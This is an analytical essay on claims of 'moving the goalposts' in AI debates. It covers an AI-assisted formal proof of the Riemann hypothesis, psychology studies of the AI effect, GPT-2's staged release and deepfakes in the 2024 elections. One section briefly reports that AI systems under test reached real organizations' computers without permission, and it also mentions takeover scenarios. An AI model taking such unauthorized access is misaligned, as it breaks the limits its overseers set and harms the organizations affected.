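Jennifer Nielsen, who has studied physics and philosophy, said on the day of the announcement that she had found a potentially fatal flaw. Two days after the joint statement, she wrote that the code did not prove the hypothesis and linked to a preprint of her own. Several accounts with more than 100,000 followers reposted her claims, and Gary Marcus helped spread them.

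The refutation could succeed only if Mathlib's statement differs from the Riemann hypothesis or several independently written checkers accepted an invalid step. Neither is impossible, but around the start of December Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reported that reviewers had raised only minor points about terminology and technique, and that nobody had documented an error serious enough to refute the proof. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medalist, had told The New York Times that he was 98 or 99 percent certain it was correct.

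A skeptic can call a proof wrong without moving the goalposts. But a skeptic who promotes the refutation as important news implies that a valid proof would also be important, and can't easily say later that it would have meant nothing.

### Correct, but without an explanation

Other critics accepted the result but complained that they had learned nothing from it. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, whom Alpöge had thanked in his note, told Quanta Magazine that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that "this doesn't answer it at all". Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal told Nature that the release was "garbled" and that Alpöge should first have written an intelligible account. The AI newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge quotes both. Brian Conrad of Stanford University objected to Alpöge's conduct, calling it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully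 understanding it.

For most of the history of mathematics, checking a proof required following its reasoning, so convincing people that a theorem was true also meant explaining why. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out that Lean can show that a theorem is true without explaining why. Alpöge did not dispute that the explanation was missing, and promised to understand the argument and "to write it properly". He had said that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages. On November 23 he called this a joke, but The Week was still repeating the figure in December.

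Readable accounts soon began to appear. Rubinstein explained the core of the argument in 15 steps, and by November 22 his document had grown to 265 pages, with several intermediate results still to be proved. Root.cz describes two longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, that AI had helped write and no independent person had fully reviewed. According to srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*, a team in Zagreb said it had produced the first complete account in article form, also with much help from AI. On December 2, Holtz (2026) gave a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, but warned in the abstract that it does not derive the arithmetic bound on which the result depends. That bound seems to belong to the first and hardest of the three stages.

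So Radziwiłł's complaint was fair in November but had lost some of its force by December. Someone can also satisfy it by writing an explanation that number theorists find illuminating. A critic who asked for such an explanation and then rejected it because a machine had helped write it would be moving the goalposts.

### De Toffoli and Duede's condition

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede make a stronger objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word, because they can in principle go through it themselves. Published proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes, but they still work because other mathematicians can grasp the ideas, discuss them and correct the errors. Proofs have therefore had to be intelligible and shareable, but a machine can check a formal proof like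 Alpöge's even if it is neither.

The proof is shareable in the sense that anyone can download the Lean file and run a checker on it. But this only replaces trust in a mathematician with trust in software. The person who runs the checker learns that the theorem is true and still could not defend a single step of the argument to a colleague.

One part of the essay is open to the charge of moving the goalposts. De Toffoli and Duede say that mathematicians widely regard formal proof as the ideal, and that the large number of formal proofs from AI might lead them "to articulate a new ideal". The publisher's summary calls the essay's account of proof "a radical new definition". The timing would look suspicious if mathematicians had praised formal proof as the highest standard until a machine met it, and then adopted a higher one.

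The mathematician Eugenia Cheng made a similar objection in The Observer. She compared the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Mount Everest, which would be a great achievement in helicopter technology but "nothing to do with mountaineering". The comparison fits the part of mathematics that people value for its own sake, but it fits less well where mathematicians wanted the result. Theorems that assumed the hypothesis now hold without that assumption, regardless of how the hypothesis was proved.

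### A dispute that began in 1976

The demand for an intelligible proof is about fifty years older than Alpöge's announcement. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that no two neighboring regions share a color. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and checked them all by computer, which took more than a thousand hours and could not be repeated by hand.

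The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko responded in 1979 with "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance". He held that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that a person can read and follow all of it. He argued that anyone who accepts the four-color theorem has changed what "proof" means, because part of the argument is an experiment run on a computer. He did not reject the theorem itself.

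Tymoczko also imagined a community of Martian mathematicians who admire a genius named Simon. At first Simon gives proofs that the others can follow, but later he announces results that nobody else can check, and they accept them because he says so. Claude resembles Simon in some ways, but mathematicians accepted the Riemann hypothesis by relying on checkers, whose rules are short enough for a person to read, rather than on Claude's authority. That put them in a better position than the Martians, though Tymoczko would still have said that the proof is not surveyable.

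In "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994), the mathematician William Thurston wrote that the controversy over the four-color theorem had little to do with doubts about its truth. He thought people wanted to understand the theorem as well as know it was true. He argued that mathematics exists to advance human understanding, and that proving theorems is only one way of doing so. He had learned this early in his career, when he proved so many results about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, that other mathematicians left the subject, partly because his papers were hard for outsiders to follow. His proofs were correct but came too quickly for his colleagues to absorb, and he judged his own work by the standard that Radziwiłł applied to Claude's.

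Later events supported his diagnosis. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-color theorem that a computer could check in full. The formal proof removed most of the remaining doubt about the theorem, but gave people no simpler reason why four colors are enough.

De Toffoli had also taken her position before the Riemann proof. In "Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics", published in 2021, she described a notion of proof that is designed for human beings and does not reduce to deduction from axioms, and she made shareability one of its conditions. She is now applying the same criterion to the Riemann proof, so the summary is wrong to use the word "new", though "radical" may be fair.

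An old criterion can still be a bad one, so this one should also be tested on proofs that don't involve machines. The classification of finite simple groups, a landmark theorem of algebra, rests on more than 10,000 pages of articles by about a hundred people, and hardly anyone has ever understood all of it. De Toffoli and Duede could answer that at least one person understood each part when it was written. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes intelligibility a matter of degree, and people will understand more of the Riemann proof as they work through it.

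The criterion also concerns proofs, not intelligence. Even if De Toffoli and Duede are right that the Lean file is not yet a proof in the full sense, Claude and Alpöge found a valid derivation that generations of mathematicians had looked for without success. The essay is about what mathematicians want, so a capability skeptic who quotes it as evidence that Claude achieved little has changed the subject to what the machine can do.

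### Did skeptics abandon a test they had set?

Anyone who accuses a skeptic of moving the goalposts here needs to show that the skeptic had earlier said a machine proof of the hypothesis would be a sign of intelligence. Radziwiłł, Granville and Conrad said nothing like this in their remarks. Public discussion in the months before the proof did treat the hypothesis as a limit that AI had not reached. In August, when Claude had made significant progress on a related problem, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier. But the article was describing the state of the problem and set no test for AI.

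Terence Tao, another Fields medalist, came closer to setting one. In March 2026 he said mathematicians were "pretty sure" a solution would require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. After the proof, The Algorithmic Bridge remarked that Claude did not seem to have invented the entirely new kinds of mathematics that mathematicians had thought necessary. If they did think so, the proof suggests they were wrong about what the problem needed, just as Hofstadter was wrong about chess. But Tao had also allowed for a new connection, and Rubinstein's account describes a surprising one between the primes and objects called elliptic curves and theta functions. Specialists will have to decide whether it is new enough. Tao himself said only that the proof would take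 time to digest.

The Algorithmic Bridge is a rare example of a newsletter that both named the hypothesis and discounted it in advance. In an August essay it called the hypothesis "a final boss" and joked that, when it fell, people would need the excuse that solving the problem "doesn't make one Riemann", who posed it. In November it repeated the joke but also said that the proof "changes everything". This was not an evasion, since the newsletter offered the excuse before the proof and conceded anyway. As a test of intelligence, however, posing a problem that occupies mathematicians for 167 years repeats Papert's superhuman human fallacy, because nearly every mathematician who has ever lived would fail it.

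### Yudkowsky's canary

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that advanced AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky wrote that people had named the hypothesis in advance, over three decades, as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He compared the proof to a private company's announcement that it had produced a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which is not yet a weapon but suggests that one may follow.

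The post names nobody who had said this earlier. The hypothesis has appeared in warnings about AI, but as a goal given to a machine. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is asked to prove it and turns the solar system into computing hardware to do so. A well-known AI textbook had earlier credited a similar idea to Marvin Minsky. In both stories, the danger comes from a machine that pursues a hard goal without limits, so any sufficiently difficult problem would have served. Neither treats a proof as a warning sign. For the same reason, it would be unfair to count the peaceful proof of 2026 against Bostrom, who was illustrating a danger and had not predicted that every system asked for this proof would behave this way.

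In his 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", Yudkowsky argued that no event would make everyone recognize at the same moment that the time to act had come. This fits awkwardly with the claim, though the two are compatible, because a canary can be a real sign even if most people ignore it. But if a canary was so widely agreed on, he should be able to say who chose it.

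His claim about forecasts is much better supported. He wrote that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. Mowshowitz confirms that this was the date on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, and adds that its forecast was in the 2040s as recently as July. Many users don't update their entries, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but not close to 2026. Only a month before the announcement, Tao had suggested that people and AI together might prove the hypothesis by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

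These forecasts show that AI's progress in mathematics surprised people, which is a problem for anyone who had confidently expected it to be slow. They are much weaker evidence about danger. Yudkowsky connects the two by predicting that the methods should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including the work of improving AI. Understanding AI describes the alternative, a world in which models solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. Researchers can find out which is right, so Yudkowsky has answered part of the fourth question. But he gave no date and wrote only of an "unpredictably immediate future", so slow progress outside mathematics for a year or two would not refute him.

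The probability rule for warners also applies here. If a proof raises Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger, the absence of a proof in earlier years should have lowered it, but only by a tiny amount, which would explain why he never said so. Suppose a warner gave the danger a probability of 0.5, thought a proof by the end of 2026 had a 1 percent chance, and would move to 0.9 if it arrived. Without a proof, the estimate should fall to (0.5 − 0.01 × 0.9) / 0.99, or about 0.496. The same arithmetic applies to the skeptics. Almost nobody expected a machine to prove the hypothesis by 2026, so the failure of machines to do so in earlier years was weak evidence that they lacked intelligence.

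A single post from before 2026 calling a machine proof of the hypothesis a warning sign would give Yudkowsky's claim some support. He also wrote that it was the challenge "most often named in advance". To establish that, someone would have to count how often warners named other challenges.

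## Experiments on how people respond to AI progress

The dispute over the Riemann proof, like the earlier ones, depends on what particular people wrote, and few of them stated a criterion in advance. Psychologists have instead looked for the AI effect in the public. They told some participants about progress in AI and compared their answers with other people's. In the best-known of these experiments, people who read about AI placed more value on the traits that machines lack but no less on the traits that machines share, which supports only part of the usual story.

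### Twenty attributes and an article about trees

In 2023, Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin of Stanford University published "The AI Effect", which reports five studies with 5,111 participants. They had the idea when AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players. They noticed that people discussing such milestones often seemed defensive and turned to what AI could not yet do, as Simmons (2023) recounts in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*.

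The researchers listed 20 human attributes, ten that AI shares and ten that they considered distinctive to humans.

| Group | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Shared with AI | Logic, language, communication, memory, computation, following rules, making forecasts, face recognition, hearing sounds, sensing temperature |
| Distinctive to humans | Humor, personality, morality, spirituality, culture, beliefs, desires, relationships, love, happiness |

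Then 200 people rated how capable humans and AI are of each of the 20 attributes. They rated humans higher on all of them, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

In the main experiment, half of about 800 participants read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and the other half read about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings than those who had read about trees.

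An article about trees differs from one about AI in many ways, so the next two studies examined other explanations. One was that people react this way whenever they think of something nonhuman in human terms. The other was that participants had guessed the study's aim and gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The effect persisted in both studies, and in the fifth study merely mentioning advances in AI produced it. Neither Simmons nor Santoro and Monin's summary for SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, gives the size of the shift. An experiment with 400 people in each group can detect quite small differences, so the effect could be reliable without being large.

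### The prediction that failed

Santoro and Monin had also predicted that people who read about AI would rate the shared attributes as less essential, but the results did not support this. Santoro told Simmons that participants did not call logic less central to human nature, even if humans are no longer the best at it.

Skeptics are usually accused of no longer giving credit for a skill once a machine has it, and of praising some other skill instead. The AI effect, as Tesler and McCorduck described it, is the first of these. Santoro and Monin found only the second, so their paper uses the name for something different from what AI researchers complain about. Their participants were like someone who still thinks chess takes a good mind but now cares more about friendship.

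A listener could easily mistake raising one trait's rating for lowering another's. Suppose people rate both logic and humor 5 out of 7, then raise humor to 5.5 after reading about AI. Logic now ranks below humor although nobody has lowered its rating, and anyone who hears only that "humor is what really matters" may assume the speaker has given up on logic.

However, the study was not a very hard test of the first half. The people in the survey still thought humans were better than AI at everything on the list, even computation. If the participants in the main experiment agreed, they had no AI advantage to explain away. Ratings for some of the shared attributes also had little room to fall. A dog can sense temperatures and detect sounds, so few people would have called these abilities essential to being human, though this can't explain why the ratings for logic and language held up.

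The question was also about being human, not about intelligence, and someone can consistently think that logic is enough to make a machine intelligent and that love is essential to being human. Santoro and Monin collected their data before ChatGPT appeared, and in their SPSP summary they ask whether people who now use such programs every day still feel threatened by them.

### Social identity theory and the Go champion

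Their explanation comes from social identity theory, which holds that people define themselves partly by the groups they belong to and want those groups to be distinct from others. When another group catches up, people can compete harder or try to change groups. They can also change the basis of the comparison, which psychologists call social creativity. Students at a school that starts losing at football, for example, might decide that they have always cared more about music. Humans can't join another species and may not be able to outperform the machines, so social creativity is the easiest response left to them.

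Cha, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness*, had already applied the theory to Go. In a preliminary study, they found that an AI's defeat of a human champion threatened people's sense that rationality and refinement set humanity apart. They then prompted participants in three studies to compare humans with machines. In the first, participants who made the comparison were more inclined than a control group to call other attributes, such as emotional responsiveness, uniquely human. In the next two, they were more inclined to rate humans above machines on such attributes. In a fourth study, people who felt humanity was no longer distinctive in the threatened attributes valued the other attributes more as part of being human.

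These responses are not equally open to criticism. Valuing emotion more is a change in preference, which nobody can refute. But if a Go match makes someone surer that only humans respond emotionally, they have become more confident in a claim about machines without new evidence, because the match did not test anyone's emotions.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, found the result that Santoro and Monin had expected but did not find. They ran three experiments with 920 participants on agency, the capacity to think and act. In the first experiment, one group read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency. A second group read that robots were still in their infancy, with the Roomba vacuum cleaner as an example, and a third read nothing. All three groups then rated seven abilities, including planning, communication and thought,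 on a scale from 1 ("more essential for robots") to 7 ("more essential for humans"). The average was 4.65 in the first group, 5.20 in the second and 5.01 in the third. The first group's average was lower than the third's by a little under half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers spread), which psychologists usually consider a small to medium effect.

The scale makes this result hard to interpret. A person who has just read that robots are good at planning may decide that planning is essential for robots and choose a lower number, without thinking planning is less important for humans. Santoro and Monin asked only about humans, so the two papers don't contradict each other. All three averages were above 4, so even the first group placed these abilities on the human side.

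In their second experiment, Xu and colleagues measured "distinctiveness threat" to find out why the ratings fell. Participants who had read about capable robots scored a point higher on the seven-point threat scale, and this difference statistically accounted for their lower ratings. But the scale measures agreement with statements like "robots blur the boundaries between humans and machines." Someone can agree with that without feeling threatened, as a description of what they have just read, so a high score isn't good evidence that they want to protect human pride.

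Other studies found people less likely to set humans apart from AI. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) questioned the same participants before and after showing them text written by language models. Afterwards, participants gave higher ratings to their own capacities to act and feel, but were less inclined to call those capacities uniquely human. This conflicts with what Cha and colleagues found about emotional responsiveness, possibly because Jacobs and colleagues showed people what a machine had written, while a comparison with machines in general leaves people free to imagine an unemotional one. PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* describes another reaction that social creativity would not predict, in which people who meet an emotionally skilled AI mentally group it with humans and then see actual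 humans as less human.

### Labels on art and advice

In other experiments, researchers show all participants the same work but tell some that a person made it and others that an AI did. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews these experiments. When people believe that a painting came from an AI, they like it less and find it less beautiful, profound and valuable. They also rate music lower and find news headlines less credible when they believe an AI produced them. The bias against AI art appears even when participants say they can't tell it from human art. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026) also found a persistent bias against creative work whose makers disclosed using AI, and linked the bias to authenticity.

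*Defending humankind* (2023) reports the experiment closest to the AI effect. People who believed an AI had made an artwork found it less creative and felt less awe, and so liked it less. The drop was larger among those who thought creativity was uniquely human. The paper suggests that by devaluing AI art, people protect a worldview in which only humans are creative.

But people could show the same pattern without feeling threatened. Someone who already believes that only humans can create will conclude, on learning that a machine produced a picture, that no creativity went into it. That person is applying an old standard consistently, whether or not the standard is a good one. The experiment would support the charge of moving the goalposts only if people adopted this belief about creativity after seeing what machines could do.

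One study in Chen, Zhu and Zheng's review comes closer to that. Participants rated an image without knowing who had made it, then lowered their ratings when they learned that an AI had. They withdrew credit they had already given, but the new information may have been relevant. Chen, Zhu and Zheng note that people value the effort behind a work and its connection to its maker, and buyers pay less for a forged painting than for the original even if they can't see any difference. Someone who had praised only the colors and then called them dull would find the change harder to explain.

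The penalty is also not universal. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) tested the prediction that an AI label would lower ratings of relationship advice. It did not, and participants preferred the AI-written advice even when the AI and human labels were swapped. But in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert and colleagues (2026) found that AI did better than human partners only when participants believed it was human. A plausible reason is that the source matters more for feeling close to someone than for finding advice useful.

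The size of a preference also depends on how researchers ask about it. In the 2025 doctoral thesis *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, Jacobs found that people favored human art over AI art more strongly when they had to choose between them than when they rated each on a numerical scale.

Whether a machine can be creative depends partly on what the word means, so these experiments don't settle the question. *Creativity Reconsidered* (2026) argues that creativity does not require conscious intention and that a definition should not exclude AI. The paper also finds signs in large collections of text that people increasingly apply the word to AI, though it calls this evidence suggestive, not conclusive. If the trend is real, ordinary usage is moving in the opposite direction from the AI effect.

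### When people don't know who made the picture

Chen, Zhu and Zheng's study examines what people believe when nobody tells them the source. In 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten posted 50 pictures, 24 by humans and 26 by AI, and asked readers to say which were which and to name a favorite. More than 11,000 people took part, and the median score for telling them apart was 60 percent, not much better than guessing.

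The researchers analyzed the answers of the 9,152 people who had named a favorite picture and judged whether a person or AI had made it. They were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human when it was their favorite, after adjusting for how human the picture looked to others and how often each respondent answered "human". The link was about as strong for AI pictures as for human ones. Among respondents with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47 percent had chosen an AI picture as their favorite, compared with 60 percent of those with the highest. In every opinion group, between 33 and 41 percent chose an AI picture as their favorite and thought a person had made it.

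People may enjoy a picture more because they think a human made it, or they may think a human made it because they enjoy it. The blog's readers named their favorites last, so their answers fit both explanations. Chen, Zhu and Zheng therefore reanalyzed an experiment in which 230 people rated poems before guessing who wrote them. For each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point scale, people were 11.5 percentage points more likely to guess that a human wrote it. Because the ratings came first, this result better fits the explanation that enjoyment leads people to guess "human", though readers may have already suspected who wrote a poem while rating it.

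If the second explanation is right, people can keep a low opinion of machines without changing their criteria. Someone who takes being moved by a picture as proof that a human made it won't count any picture as evidence against their belief that AI art is lifeless until they learn its source. The study did not record what respondents said about their favorites after learning the answers, when some would have had to change their minds about either the picture or AI art.

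### Motives and reasons

Skeptics' new criteria could be right even if this research showed that every skeptic raises the bar because AI threatens them, since having a motive to believe something does not make it false. If Hofstadter had lowered his opinion of chess because Deep Blue upset him, for example, the program would still have been unable to discuss poetry, which was his reason for no longer treating chess as a sign of general intelligence.

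The experiments also measured what members of the public value, and none of the participants had a published criterion to defend. In most of the experiments, each person answered only once and the researchers compared groups. A difference between groups shows that reading about AI changed the average answer. It doesn't show whether any particular person abandoned a standard, or whether an expert who did so had a good reason.

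Motives matter when someone offers no reason beyond their own judgment. If an expert would call any test worthless once a machine passed it, even a sound one, the expert's saying so is no evidence of a flaw. Likewise, if a warner would say the danger is still coming after any number of quiet years, the warner's saying so is no evidence that it is. AI researchers who complain about the AI effect also have a motive, since they want credit for their work. In the experiments described here, psychologists tested only one of these suspicions. In none of them did researchers warn people of a danger, let it fail to appear, and then ask what they believed, although research on how experts explain failed forecasts comes closer.

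To test directly whether skeptics move the goalposts, researchers could ask people to name something a machine would have to do to count as intelligent, show them a machine doing it, and then ask the same question again. A second group would have to watch a person or an animal do the same thing. If both groups dropped the criterion, they would probably have learned that the task was easier than they thought, but if only the group that watched the machine dropped it, that group would need to explain what the machine had done differently.

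## Warnings about AI misuse and runaway agents, and what was said afterwards

Warners' claims are better documented than those of most capability skeptics, because companies and research institutes publish warnings under their own names and with dates. Two of these warnings were followed by little of the harm they described. OpenAI held back a text generator in 2019 for fear of misuse, and several institutions expected AI fakes to disrupt the 2024 elections. In 2026, risk skeptics had to explain events that seemed to contradict them, when AI systems under test reached the computers of real organizations without permission.

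### GPT-2 and its staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. The model could continue a prompt for a page or more in mostly coherent prose. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would publish only a much smaller version, because it feared that people would use such models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It could imagine people using them to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and automate spam and phishing (deceptive messages meant to steal passwords or money).

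OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 was more cautious than its later reputation suggests. OpenAI reported that the model needed a few tries to produce a good sample and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. The company was "not sure" that withholding the model was right. It knew other researchers could reproduce the work, and hoped only to limit who did so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences. It gave no probability or expected date for misuse.

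In May the company adopted what it called a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time while outside researchers studied them. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the versions on a scale up to 10. The table gives each version's size in parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility |
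|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | – |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | 6.91 |

OpenAI came closest to stating a criterion in August 2019. Its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* said the company planned to release the full model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the August version could change this plan. OpenAI released the full model in November, and its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had not seen anyone do so.

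OpenAI reported little sign of misuse and acted on that result by releasing the model. Few people in this dispute have reported and acted on such a result. OpenAI did not claim that holding the model back had prevented misuse. It did add that it could not be aware of all threats, and that people would be more likely to misuse text generators once these became more reliable. If it had used either qualification as a reason to keep withholding the model, no result could have counted against its original warning.

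### False alarm, rehearsal or early warning

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, Princeton computer scientists and two of the best-known risk skeptics, treat the warning about GPT-2 as a false alarm. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they put GPT-2 first in a list of AI releases that people expected to cause waves of misinformation.

If investigators had traced a flood of fake news or spam to GPT-2, nobody could now call the warning a false alarm. Anyone could download the full model from November 2019, a year before an American presidential election, but Kapoor and Narayanan write that similar fears about the 2020 election were not borne out.

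The same dates would refute the claim that the staged release prevented misuse, because things stayed quiet after the nine-month precaution ended. The credibility scores also count against it, because the version available from August was almost as convincing as the one OpenAI was still holding back. If would-be misusers had been waiting only for convincing text, some should have started in August.

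Others remember the episode as useful practice. OpenAI called it a "test case" for developers of later models, and concluded in its own report that the staged release and the research partnerships were worth repeating, according to MIT Technology Review. This description could hold whether or not anyone misused the model, since practice can be useful either way. It would fail if nobody had learned anything that affected a decision, but the Cornell survey showed a small gain in credibility between the last two versions, which made OpenAI "more inclined" to release the larger one. OpenAI had already called the decision an experiment in its February announcement and said it hoped the decision would serve as a case study, so it didn't invent the description later to cover an embarrassment.

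The third description, that the warning was right but came early, is the easiest to abuse. OpenAI wrote in August 2019 that the problems of large models would "grow, rather than diminish, over time". It gave no date, so one quiet year can't refute the claim. The claim would be weakened if much better text generators were freely available for a long time and misuse did not increase, and Kapoor and Narayanan argue that this is roughly what happened. Meta released LLaMA, a far more powerful model, in 2023, and by the end of 2024 Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no evidence that anyone had used it or its rivals to persuade voters on a large scale. Some of the misuses OpenAI imagined had appeared by then, including faked images and automated accounts. Whether that vindicates the warning depends on how much misuse OpenAI expected, and it had said only "at scale".

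### Deepfakes in the elections of 2024

The warnings about 2024 were more specific because they concerned scheduled elections. More than two billion people voted that year, and many institutions expected deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or recordings made with AI) to mislead them. In January, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the world's most severe short-term risk and said AI was amplifying material that "could destabilize societies". *Systemic Vulnerabilities, MIL, Disinformation Threats* (2024), a risk assessment from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), said AI-generated content posed an "unprecedented challenge" to the European elections because it could mislead voters on a large scale. It added that the new techniques did not yet seem to be widely used.

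The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, issued its warning on May 29, five weeks before a general election. *Time running out to counter AI threats before election* (Horton, 2024) reported that the institute's researchers wanted regulators to use a "rapidly diminishing window of opportunity" to protect trust in the vote. According to TechInformed, the institute's report found signs of AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023, and a limited effect on particular results. The institute was more concerned about a "degraded and polarised information space" and the use of deepfakes to harass people, and it did not forecast that deepfakes would decide the election.

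The institute later counted 16 confirmed cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes that went viral during the British election, and 11 in the European and French elections combined, according to the IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). The American presidential campaign produced "far higher" volumes, though the institute still considered them moderate, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024). In January 2025 Sam Stockwell, who led this research, told a parliamentary committee that there was no conclusive evidence of a meaningful effect on any result. He gave two reasons in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*: AI produced only a small part of the misleading material, and most of the people who consumed deepfakes already agreed with them.

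Kapoor and Narayanan used a different collection, the 78 cases of AI use in elections worldwide that *Wired* magazine had recorded. They sorted the cases by apparent intent and found that 39 were not deceptive. In 19 of the 22 cases where candidates or supporters used AI for campaigning, they seemed to want better campaign material, and one candidate with laryngitis openly used a copy of his own voice. For each of the other 39 cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making the same fake without AI, for example by hiring an actor or a video editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also cited a count of misinformation about the American election in which "cheap fakes", made by ordinary editing or mislabeling, were seven times as common as AI fakes.

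They concluded that the supply of fakes had never limited misinformation. People look for claims that suit their existing views, and a crude fake is enough for someone who already wants to believe it. The security expert Bruce Schneier agreed, writing in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election* that people share such material as a form of social signaling. In PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, he said that two of the biggest false stories of the American campaign, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief, spread without AI driving them.

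Kapoor and Narayanan had an interest in their study's result, because they had predicted before 2024 that AI would not cause a "misinformation apocalypse". They were open about the study's weak points. The database may have missed many cases, although another list, which started earlier, had only 133 entries. It included one video that used an actor and no AI. They also corrected their introduction, which had first said that most of the uses were not deceptive when the figure was exactly half. None of these problems is large enough to turn 78 cases into the disruption people had feared. But a count of fakes can't measure their effect, and PolitiFact also quoted the researcher Daniel Schiff, who thought deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties.

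### Whether the harm was prevented, delayed or hidden

By the probability rule, someone who thought serious disruption likely has to become less worried after a quiet election, unless something else explains the quiet. Warners can say that precautions prevented the harm, that it is still to come, or that it happened unnoticed. Each of these explanations is sometimes true, but each needs evidence other than the quiet itself.

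The claim that a precaution prevented a harm gains support if the harm occurred where nobody took the precaution, if it stopped soon after the precaution began, or if would-be offenders say they held back because of it. The 2024 elections offer a little evidence of the second kind. In January, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls that used a fake recording of President Biden's voice to urge them not to vote in the primary. PolitiFact reports that a street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1, and that the consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. Nobody repeated the stunt, which could be because the penalties deterred people or because the call hadn't worked.

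*Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports testimony from influencers, political consultants and other creators that they made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone, to limit legal trouble and damage to their reputations. This is good evidence that the prospect of punishment or disgrace restrained them. It is weaker evidence that the warnings of 2024 did, because people had reputations to lose long before anyone warned about deepfakes, and the American rules against telephone calls like the fake Biden one were already years old. Quick exposure is another possible safeguard. *AI-pocalypse Now?* (Carr and Köhler, 2024), a Munich Security Conference analysis, notes that people soon exposed the Biden call and the deepfakes in Taiwan's January election, and that attempts to debunk them followed. Warnings may well have made journalists quicker to check, but showing this would require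 comparing their speed with earlier years.

A better test was available but seems to have attracted little interest. Late in the American campaign, Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering questions about the election, while Perplexity did not. If the restriction protected voters, Perplexity's users should have held more false beliefs about how and when to vote than similar people who used the other chatbots.

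A warner who claims that harm is only delayed has to identify what was missing and show that it is coming. Stockwell (2025), in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, noted that AI tools had "rapidly evolved" since 2024. That supports the claim only if the quality of the tools was what had prevented harm. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that it wasn't, so better fakes should make little difference at the next election either. The two accounts make different predictions, and another count could favor one of them.

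Stockwell had also made a more specific prediction in his evidence to Parliament. He said the danger was greater in local elections, where fewer fact-checkers are watching and voters are more open-minded about the candidates. If researchers count deepfakes in local contests and find as little effect as in national ones, that will be evidence against this version of the argument that the harm is delayed. Because it can be tested, his prediction is much better than simply saying that the worst is yet to come.

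Hidden harm is the hardest of the three to support, because it requires evidence from outside the usual reports. Software that detects AI text is of limited help. OpenAI's detector for GPT-2 caught about 95 percent of the full model's output, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used on its own. Suppose that 100 posts out of 10,000 come from the model, and that the detector also wrongly flags 5 percent of the human posts. It would flag 95 machine posts and 495 human posts, so about five out of six flagged posts would be human. Researchers could get better evidence by recording what a random sample of people see online, or by obtaining a campaign's internal files. Without such evidence, the claim that harm happened but nobody noticed can't be refuted, just like the parapsychologist's claim of a negative psychic force.

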